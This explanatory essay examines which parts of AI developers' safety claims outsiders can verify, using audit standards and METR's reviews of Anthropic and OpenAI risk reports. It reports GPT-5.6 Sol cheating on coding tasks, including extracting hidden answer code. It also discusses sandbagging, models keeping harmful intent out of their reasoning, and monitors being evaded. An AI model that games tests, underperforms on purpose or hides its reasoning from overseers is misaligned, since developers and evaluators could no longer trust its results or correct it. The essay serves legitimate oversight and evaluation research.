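# Partial Verifiability of AI Safety Claims When Decisive Inputs Stay Private

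## Which parts of a safety claim an outsider can check

Companies that build advanced AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. A typical claim applies a rule to facts that the company supplies. For example, the rule may limit how well a model can score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the company reports the score. Customers, regulators and independent researchers can often read the rule and confirm that the company applied it, but they can seldom see where the facts came from, so they must take the company's word for them. Auditors of company accounts face the same difficulty, and some of the clearest thinking about it comes from their profession.

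Suppose a developer's rule permits releasing a model that completes fewer than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, such as writing code that breaks into a computer. The developer runs the test and reports that the model completed 12. Anyone can confirm that 12 is below 20. The count of 12 is a *decisive input*, meaning a fact used in a safety rule that could change the conclusion if it were different. The model would still meet the rule if the true count were 14, but not if it were 22.

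*AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, distinguishes recalculation from reperformance. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic, such as confirming that 12 is below 20. Reperformance means independently carrying out the company's procedure again. Recalculation catches a developer whose disclosed figures break its own rule, but it catches little else, and a claim that passes this check can still fail in at least five ways.

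### Five questions about the number 12

*Execution* concerns whether the developer ran the stated rule, test or program as described. For example, the published description might give the model ten attempts at each task and a set of hacking tools, while the staff, short of time, allowed one attempt and no tools. The reported 12 would then be a correct count from a weaker test. An outsider who asks for a run on the developer's own machines may not even know which program was run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever operates a computer can pretend to run one program while running another and send back false results. The obvious remedy is reperformance, in which the outsider reruns the test, but this requires access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, has auditors rerun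 a sample of a company's internal tests only at the second of four *assurance levels* and above. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion is right, given what the auditor could see.

*Identity* is the question of whether the model, data or system that someone checked is the one the claim is about, such as the one customers use. A developer could run a test exactly as described, but on a smaller, weaker model than the one it sells. Customers would struggle to notice, because most of them reach a model through an online connection that takes in questions and returns answers. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that such users cannot tell which version is answering them. The provider may be serving one that is cheaper to run. Identity can also fail when the model stays the same.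 Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, and the system in use gradually becomes less like the one tested.

*Accuracy* is whether the inputs are true. A person or program has to judge whether the model completed each task, and that judgement can be wrong. If the grader marked ten successes as failures, the real count was 22 and the model should have failed. When auditors use information that a company produced, the PCAOB's evidence standard requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The PCAOB staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists this testing among the common areas of deficiency. Some auditors fall short even though they belong to a regulated profession and have a right to ask for the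 company's books, a right that most readers of an AI company's safety report lack.

*Completeness* means that the developer left out nothing relevant. If the developer dropped an earlier run of the same test that scored 31, the published report is misleading even though every number in it is true. The developer may have had a good reason to discard the run, such as a software crash halfway through or an early model version that nobody meant to release. But an outsider who does not know about the run cannot ask for the reason or judge it.

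Selection of this kind can greatly distort a reported score even when nobody falsifies a result. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading laboratory privately tested 27 variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI systems, and then published the top scorer. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would want the lowest score. Suppose a model completes each task with probability 0.2, so its average score is 20, exactly at the limit. If the tasks are independent, a single run gives 12 or fewer only about 2.5 per cent of the time. If the developer runs the test 27 times and reports the lowest score, the chance that it is 12 or fewer is 1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁷, or about one half. A reader who sees only a reported score of 12 can't tell whether it came from a single run or was the lowest of 27.

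*Adequacy* is whether the rule supports the safety claim when applied correctly to true and complete inputs. The 100 tasks may not measure the danger. They could be textbook exercises when the real threat is a sustained attack over several days. The model may also deliberately underperform, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems grow more capable. In that case, the count of 12 would be accurate but would understate what the model can do.

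*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how much adequacy can depend on the scoring method, a choice that looks like a technical detail. The researchers used five public tests of harmful behaviour, each with its own prompts and automated scorer. They collected one answer per prompt from each of 13 openly available models and ran the same answers through all five scorers. For the prompts from one test, ForbiddenQuestions, that test's own scorer marked about 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while the other four marked roughly 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent unsafe. A rule with a limit of 20 per cent would therefore pass these models, taken together, under one scorer and fail them under the other four, even though the answers were the same. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across scorers, but those in the middle moved, one of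 them by nine places out of 13. Such shifts are important because a release rule matters most for models near its limit.

The problem extends beyond these five tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found significant shortcomings in what they measure and how. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes a review of 445 articles about AI tests in general, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to the survey, a test can also return the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to cover. So reperformance, the strongest check on execution, does not check adequacy. Outsiders can argue about adequacy without the developer's help better than about any other question, but only if they can see the tasks and the scoring method, which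 they often cannot.

### Why the inputs stay private

Developers and evaluators have four main reasons for keeping this material to themselves, and all four are respectable.

Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason for keeping inputs private. A model's *weights* are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the product. Trask and colleagues describe the weights as a massive capital investment, which is why most outside evaluators struggle to obtain them. Less sensitive documents can also reveal a lot, such as a full record of tests, which would show a rival which versions the developer tried and where each one fell short.

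Some of the evidence for a safety claim is too hazardous to publish. If a model succeeds at 12 dangerous tasks, the records needed to confirm that count may amount to 12 sets of working instructions. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should remain confidential.

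Developers also have security reasons to keep files private, often the same files they withhold for commercial reasons. An attacker could study any description of a safety filter that is precise enough for an outsider to verify. Stolen weights would be more dangerous still, because a thief could run them without any of the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

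Finally, the evaluator, rather than the developer, may refuse to publish the 100 tasks, because the developer would see them too. Test questions that reach the developer can end up in the training data for its next model, deliberately or by accident, and Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models in one study. A leak inflates the score on an ordinary test of ability, but on a test for danger, a developer that has the questions could lower the score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes hardware that could verify such tests, raises the concern that a developer might train its model to underperform on those particular tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

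California's *SB 53* requires transparency from developers of the most capable AI models but lets them redact what they publish. The permitted grounds for redaction are trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

These reasons for secrecy apply equally to a developer whose count is wrong and one whose count is right, so a blacked-out page is weak evidence either way. Some of the secrecy is also avoidable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a gap between the secure auditing arrangements that are possible and those in place, though it acknowledges that some trade-off between scrutiny and security will remain.

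### Honest error and deception

A reported figure can be wrong by mistake or because someone lied. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud in financial audits, distinguishes the two mainly by intent. The false figure may be the same in both cases, but the state of the evidence behind it tends to differ.

If the grader who marked ten successes as failures made an honest mistake, the records of all 100 tasks are still in the folder. An auditor who picks 20 of them at random and regrades them has about a nine in ten chance of drawing at least one of the bad marks. But if the developer knew about the ten successes and rewrote those records before handing over the folder, an auditor who does the same work with the same care finds nothing. The fraud standard warns that procedures that are effective for detecting error may be ineffective for detecting fraud. People who commit fraud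 withhold or forge documents, and several employees may agree on one misleading story. The PCAOB adds that auditors are neither trained nor expected to be experts in spotting forgeries.

Managers can deceive others without conspiring, by talking themselves into a misstatement. They may see it as an aggressive reading of complicated rules or as something they will correct next quarter. A team under pressure to release a model could similarly persuade itself that the run scoring 31 was "unrepresentative". An outsider would find it very hard to tell that team from one with a sound technical reason for discounting the run. A missing file also proves little, because people sometimes lose files by accident.

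Deception is usually harder to catch than honest error, but not always. Whistleblower protection depends on someone inside knowing the truth. If the whole staff believes a faulty count, nobody has anything to disclose, and separate interviews will all produce the same wrong answer.

### Statements, signatures and proofs

A *representation* is a company's formal statement of fact to an evaluator or auditor, such as "We ran this test once." Unless someone checks the statement, the evaluator or auditor is taking the company's word for it. Under an archived PCAOB standard, auditors may count representations as evidence but may not substitute them for their own procedures.

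"Attestation" can mean a statement that a person signs, as in law and accounting, or a report that a chip signs, as in computing. Brundage and colleagues use both meanings, asking for "attestations about training processes" at their lowest assurance level and for "hardware attestation" at their highest. Using two names is safer because it avoids confusion. A *compliance statement* is a statement, signed by a company or its auditor, that the company followed stated rules. *Remote attestation* is a report of which software is running on a machine, signed with a key stored in the chip. In the scheme set out in the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a technical specification for the internet, one machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a third party decides whether to trust the machine. A person can sign a statement about anything, including whether any runs are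 missing, and can be wrong or lying about all of it. The chip's report is much harder to forge but covers far less. It can identify the program that counted to 12, but it can't show that the records given to the program were true.

A *commitment* is a short published code that ties its owner to one version of a secret file. The code reveals nothing about the file's contents, and the owner cannot later pass off a different file as the original. Balan and colleagues call these properties "hiding" and "binding". If a developer published a commitment to its weights before a test, outsiders could detect a later swap. A commitment does not show that a record is true, only that it has not been changed since.

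A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that someone correctly ran a computation on secret data, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The developer could use one to prove, without disclosing a committed results file, that the file contains fewer than 20 successes. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that such proofs can also show that a model came from a declared training procedure and a committed dataset.

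A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a chip that runs programs on encrypted data which the machine's owner cannot read. A developer can load its model and an evaluator can load its questions without either seeing the other's input. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the need for trust but does not remove it, since the chip's maker and the machine's operator could still collude.

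An outsider cannot use any of these devices to confirm that the developer gave the model a fair test or kept every run. That requires an *outside anchor*, a source that provides evidence about a hidden input and is not controlled by the party making the claim. Similarly, under the PCAOB's auditing standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from the company's internal sources alone. In the case of the 12, an anchor might be a cloud provider's bill for enough computing to run the test three times, when the developer has reported one run.

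## The developer's answers behind outside evaluations by METR

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit organisation that studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for most of its work. METR reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes significant use of free access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR needs the developer's help to test a model before release or to learn how the developer trained it, and some of that help consists of answers that METR cannot check.

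### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its Claude models might commit sabotage (Anthropic, 2025). The report covered harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting security holes in the company's code or corrupting the training data of its successors. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Much of the argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

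Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the exercise as practice for a safety argument that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. Opus 4 was already in use and no release depended on the outcome, so Anthropic had less reason to slant its answers than a developer preparing to release a model would.

Anthropic gave METR a good deal of private material. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the risk report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 fell below a danger threshold for autonomy. Staff answered questions in writing and on calls. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had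 tested an early version of Opus 4.

The exchange lasted about two months and changed both documents. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. METR eventually agreed that the risk was low.

### What the checklist asked

Near the start, METR asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist* of ten assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had first used such a checklist earlier that year with OpenAI, when evaluating GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Each answer is what auditors call a representation.

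Several items asked Anthropic to confirm that METR was seeing the model at its best. Anthropic had to confirm that METR's access let it get roughly the highest performance anyone had seen inside the company, and that no special tool or setting unlocked abilities METR had not heard about. The claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks was based largely on watching it fail at them. If Anthropic's engineers had a setup in which it succeeded, those failures would be weak evidence of the model's limits.

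A model can also fail because someone trained it to, or because it is *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below its ability). METR therefore used the checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm that no training had reduced the relevant abilities. It also asked whether anyone had seen the model sandbag at any stage of training, and whether the monitoring would have been expected to detect it.

The most detailed items dealt with the model's *chain of thought* (CoT), the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reviewers read this text for signs of bad intentions, so they need to know that it is the original rather than a tidied summary, and that training has not taught the model to keep such signs out of it. METR also asked whether the model did an unusual amount of computation between one piece of text and the next, because any planning done there would not appear in the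 CoT.

Finally, the checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be. This question makes the developer responsible for identifying anything METR had failed to ask about.

Many of the items are worded in terms of what people know, such as that there is "no known reason" to distrust the reasoning text, or that the model "is not known to possess" some hidden ability. This wording is fair to the developer, which cannot vouch for what it hasn't discovered, but the developer can then answer truthfully and still leave METR with a false impression.

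### The answer that changed

One of Anthropic's first answers turned out to be doubtful. Much of a model's later training scores its output and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring covers the chain of thought and marks down passages about deceiving people, the model may learn to stop deceiving people, or it may only learn to stop writing about it. The chain of thought may contain no such passages in either case, so a reviewer who wants to rely on it has to know how much of this training pressure the developer applied.

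In its checklist response, Anthropic indicated that the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic wrote that training had applied some pressure that "likely disincentivized" its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It attributed the earlier confusion to "internal miscommunications" that came to light only because of METR's questions.

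This appears to have been an honest mistake. A company that meant to mislead METR would have had little reason to investigate its own answer and report that it was wrong. Anthropic already had the evidence, but whoever filled in the checklist either had not seen it or had not understood it. METR's request for details gave someone a reason to check the answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released that same month, gives a milder account. It says only that parts of the training of earlier models "could in principle have" penalised unwanted content in the reasoning text, and that this did not apply to Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said that its work with METR had sped up some of the changes in its practices.

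The correction mattered because Anthropic relied on the chain of thought in several places. All three of its tests of sabotage ability monitored the model's reasoning in some form. Anthropic based its finding that Opus 4 did not sandbag mainly on the model's reasoning text. It also expected its monitors to catch many sabotage attempts because the model would probably write down what it was doing.

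The correction weakens some of this evidence more than the rest. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers gave the model an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one and told it to avoid detection. With its reasoning switched on, Opus 4 could not stop mentioning the harmful task. That result holds up fairly well, since a model that had thoroughly learned to keep quiet would presumably have done so there. The correction does more to weaken evidence that consists of finding nothing suspicious in the model's written reasoning. METR argued that Opus 4 might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without needing to reason about them in writing, and that training pressure made this more plausible.

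METR listed this as a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It still accepted the overall conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. So the amount of training pressure did not decide the outcome in 2025. It could easily become a decisive input for a more capable model, because METR could no longer rely on the model being too weak to do much damage.

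### What METR could not check

After reading the checklist answers, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen them, to see whether they would give the same account. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very small sample. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen person would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching someone who knew, and ten such interviews would have about a 65 per cent chance.

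METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of *effective compute*, a measure of how much computation would have been needed to train a model to the same standard with some fixed set of methods. These estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was a modest step up from earlier models, whose limits were familiar. A much larger increase would have made that familiarity less reassuring. Anthropic explained how it had calculated the figures, but METR did not see enough to confirm them and had to take them largely on trust. METR did have some evidence of its own from separately measuring how well Claude models performed on long software tasks. Anthropic removed the figures from the public report, which METR considered appropriate. METR said the only redactions material to its assessment were these figures and some details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1.

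METR also could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers. Readers can see all ten assumptions and know that one answer about training pressure needed correcting, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic confirmed, qualified or declined to confirm the other assumptions. METR had also withheld material from its GPT-5 report, including some of the checklist's wording, although Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions. METR has reviewed later Anthropic reports, and METR (2026) covers the section on automated research and development in the February 2026 risk report.

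### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three estimates

METR can avoid some of these problems by testing a model itself. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited chain of thought, and a setup guide for outside testers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents used inside four large developers.

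The main test measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

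METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, depending on what it did with the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The way cheating is scored can have such a large effect because it can move the success rate well above or below half. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. Discarding the four attempts leaves three successes out of six,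 or 50 per cent, which puts the horizon at exactly that length but bases it on less data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. But copying a hidden answer is poor evidence that the model could have written the program, so counting that as a success can greatly overstate its ability. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

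METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

OpenAI controlled the benchmark scores. METR began with a test it ran itself, but when that test broke down, it had to rely partly on results from OpenAI. Anyone using those scores needs to know how OpenAI ran the tests, which results it chose to share and how it treated cheating, since a model that exploits flaws in METR's tasks may well exploit flaws in other tests. The trend is more reliable in this respect because no single developer controls it. It makes a sudden leap unlikely but cannot rule one out, which is partly why evaluators test each new model.

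METR also found some reassurance in the incidents OpenAI had reported of GPT-5.6 Sol cheating or concealing what it had done. It reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably catch something worse. That inference depends on OpenAI having monitored its internal use closely, shared what it found and refrained from training against the chain of thought. Anthropic's first checklist answer on that last point had been wrong. Transformer also notes that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did. The model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without writing it down. METR acknowledged that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model is learning to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

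### OpenAI's right to block publication

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Anthropic had also reviewed the 2025 report before publication and requested no changes.

METR gave several reasons for accepting OpenAI's terms. Developers will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and it is reasonable for them to check that a report does not accidentally reveal trade secrets. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for such leaks, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It remained free to publish anything based only on public information. It also wanted to try methods of outside evaluation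 without first negotiating a formal oversight role.

These are sensible reasons for an evaluator that depends on voluntary access. But an informal understanding is easiest to keep when the findings are mild, and both of these evaluations reached conclusions the developer could accept. If a company blocked a harsher evaluation, the public might never learn about it. METR warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", and had already explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything.

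### What questions and interviews can catch

Follow-up questions work best when the correct answer is recorded somewhere in the company but the person answering has not looked it up. Requests for a calculation or a description of the training process are harder to answer from memory than yes-or-no questions. Interviewers can also discover that two teams believe different things, which seems to be roughly what had happened at Anthropic.

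Both methods are much weaker against deliberate deception. Managers who agree on a false account can prepare for follow-up questions, and they have considerable influence over which employees an evaluator meets. METR took one useful precaution by asking Anthropic to make its checklist answers available to its own staff, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked whether any employees had blown the whistle. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage, but METR had to take this answer on trust too.

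Neither method can catch an error that nobody in the company has noticed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes one such error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the reasoning of several later Claude models to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. An evaluator could have discovered it only by examining the training system.

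## Evidence that reviewers saw and the public did not: Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic published the first of its *risk reports* in February 2026. In each one, the company describes ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, argues how likely each is, and rates the risk, for example as "low" or "very low". The second report came out in August, ran to 186 pages, and included models Anthropic had not released.

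Much of the evidence in these reports comes from inside Anthropic, and the public sees only part of it. METR usually sees more. When it reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Someone who reads only the public documents has to trust both organisations, because Anthropic could supply wrong figures or METR could misread correct ones. The reader can't detect either mistake without seeing the figures.

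### The staff survey in the February report

The February report assessed the risk that a model could take over research and development, in AI or another field, and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Its evidence included an internal survey of how staff used the model. The survey was sensible because researchers who work with a model every day should be among the first to notice if it can do their jobs.

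In May 2026, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating. It thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to the number of people surveyed, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions.

A survey's sample size and wording limit what it can show. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, and all 20 say no. Even if the company picked the 20 at random, up to 14 per cent of its researchers could think the answer was yes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a model that saves people an hour a week from one that does half their work. That difference is relevant to another of METR's objections, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

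A bigger survey with better questions would still depend on people judging correctly how much AI helps them. METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Informal polls that Anthropic staff took part in later that year have the same weakness. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer in October was about 12 times. METR considered the polls very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, but the polls are clearly a poor guide to how much faster the models are improving.

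METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of the survey. This looks like an honest mistake, but a reader with only the published summary could not have found it.

METR published two versions of its review. The original assesses the section as METR received it, and the updated version accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommended reading the original and listed the differences in an appendix. This is more open than the common practice of correcting a draft in private and publishing only the final text.

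METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of two kinds of evidence that Anthropic did not control, METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. If Anthropic had not released the model and only its staff could use it, the absence of public reports would have meant very little.

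A report can also depend on hidden evidence without containing any redactions. In the updated review, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but the section still relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

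### Withheld examples in the August report

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for one category of chemical and biological risk also rose, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters.

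The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are about Anthropic's defences, such as the claim that they would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not an outside check, because Anthropic controls Claude.

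METR's assessment of this section came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the available methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

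The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a description of how a model got past a monitor could help someone do it again. But anyone who relied on the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

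Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for not blocking such a critical review. But the veto had the same drawback as OpenAI's power over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and Anthropic's restraint in this case doesn't remove it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

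METR had much more access for its next piece of work, published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of that speedup was due to AI.

METR's review ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR never asked to try the unreleased models, and that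 the access exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR could therefore question Anthropic's interpretation of its records much more closely than before, but it still worked largely from those records.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear goals and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's.

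The part of the argument that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. From these figures, a reader could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had almost tripled its pace. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see.

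Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Another expert might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently, so the redactions prevent readers from judging the interpretation as well as checking the numbers. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

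The same is true of METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, but it disclosed the cancellation, so readers know the question is still open.

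### A threshold at two and an estimate of 1.97

On the same day, METR published a companion review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's *early warning threshold*, a level that should alert the company before the danger becomes severe.

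The disagreement appears to be about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa compares the two versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

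Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with the estimate of 1.97, but it was misleading. Nobody can measure the speed of research to within two per cent, so the estimate gives almost no reason to think that the true value is below two rather than above it. Someone who read "not yet" would probably have imagined a comfortable gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider could have correctly applied Anthropic's rule to its public statement without learning how close the result was.

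The delay of about 16 weeks between 15 July and the publication of METR's review also matters. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it could make as much progress in that time as it once made in 32 weeks.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR now begins its reports with a *redaction statement*, a short note on whether the company removed anything and whether the removals mattered. The wording varies a lot.

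| METR publication in 2026 | Content of the redaction statement |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Except where the text notes it, companies redacted nothing else important to the conclusions |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Automated research review, 5 November | The review describes every redaction important to its conclusions |
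| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

If METR states that no redaction affected its conclusions, readers learn that METR knows what the company removed and would conclude the same with those passages included. That is better evidence than the company's own assurance, because the company has more to gain from hiding an awkward fact. For its November work, METR had an agreed right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

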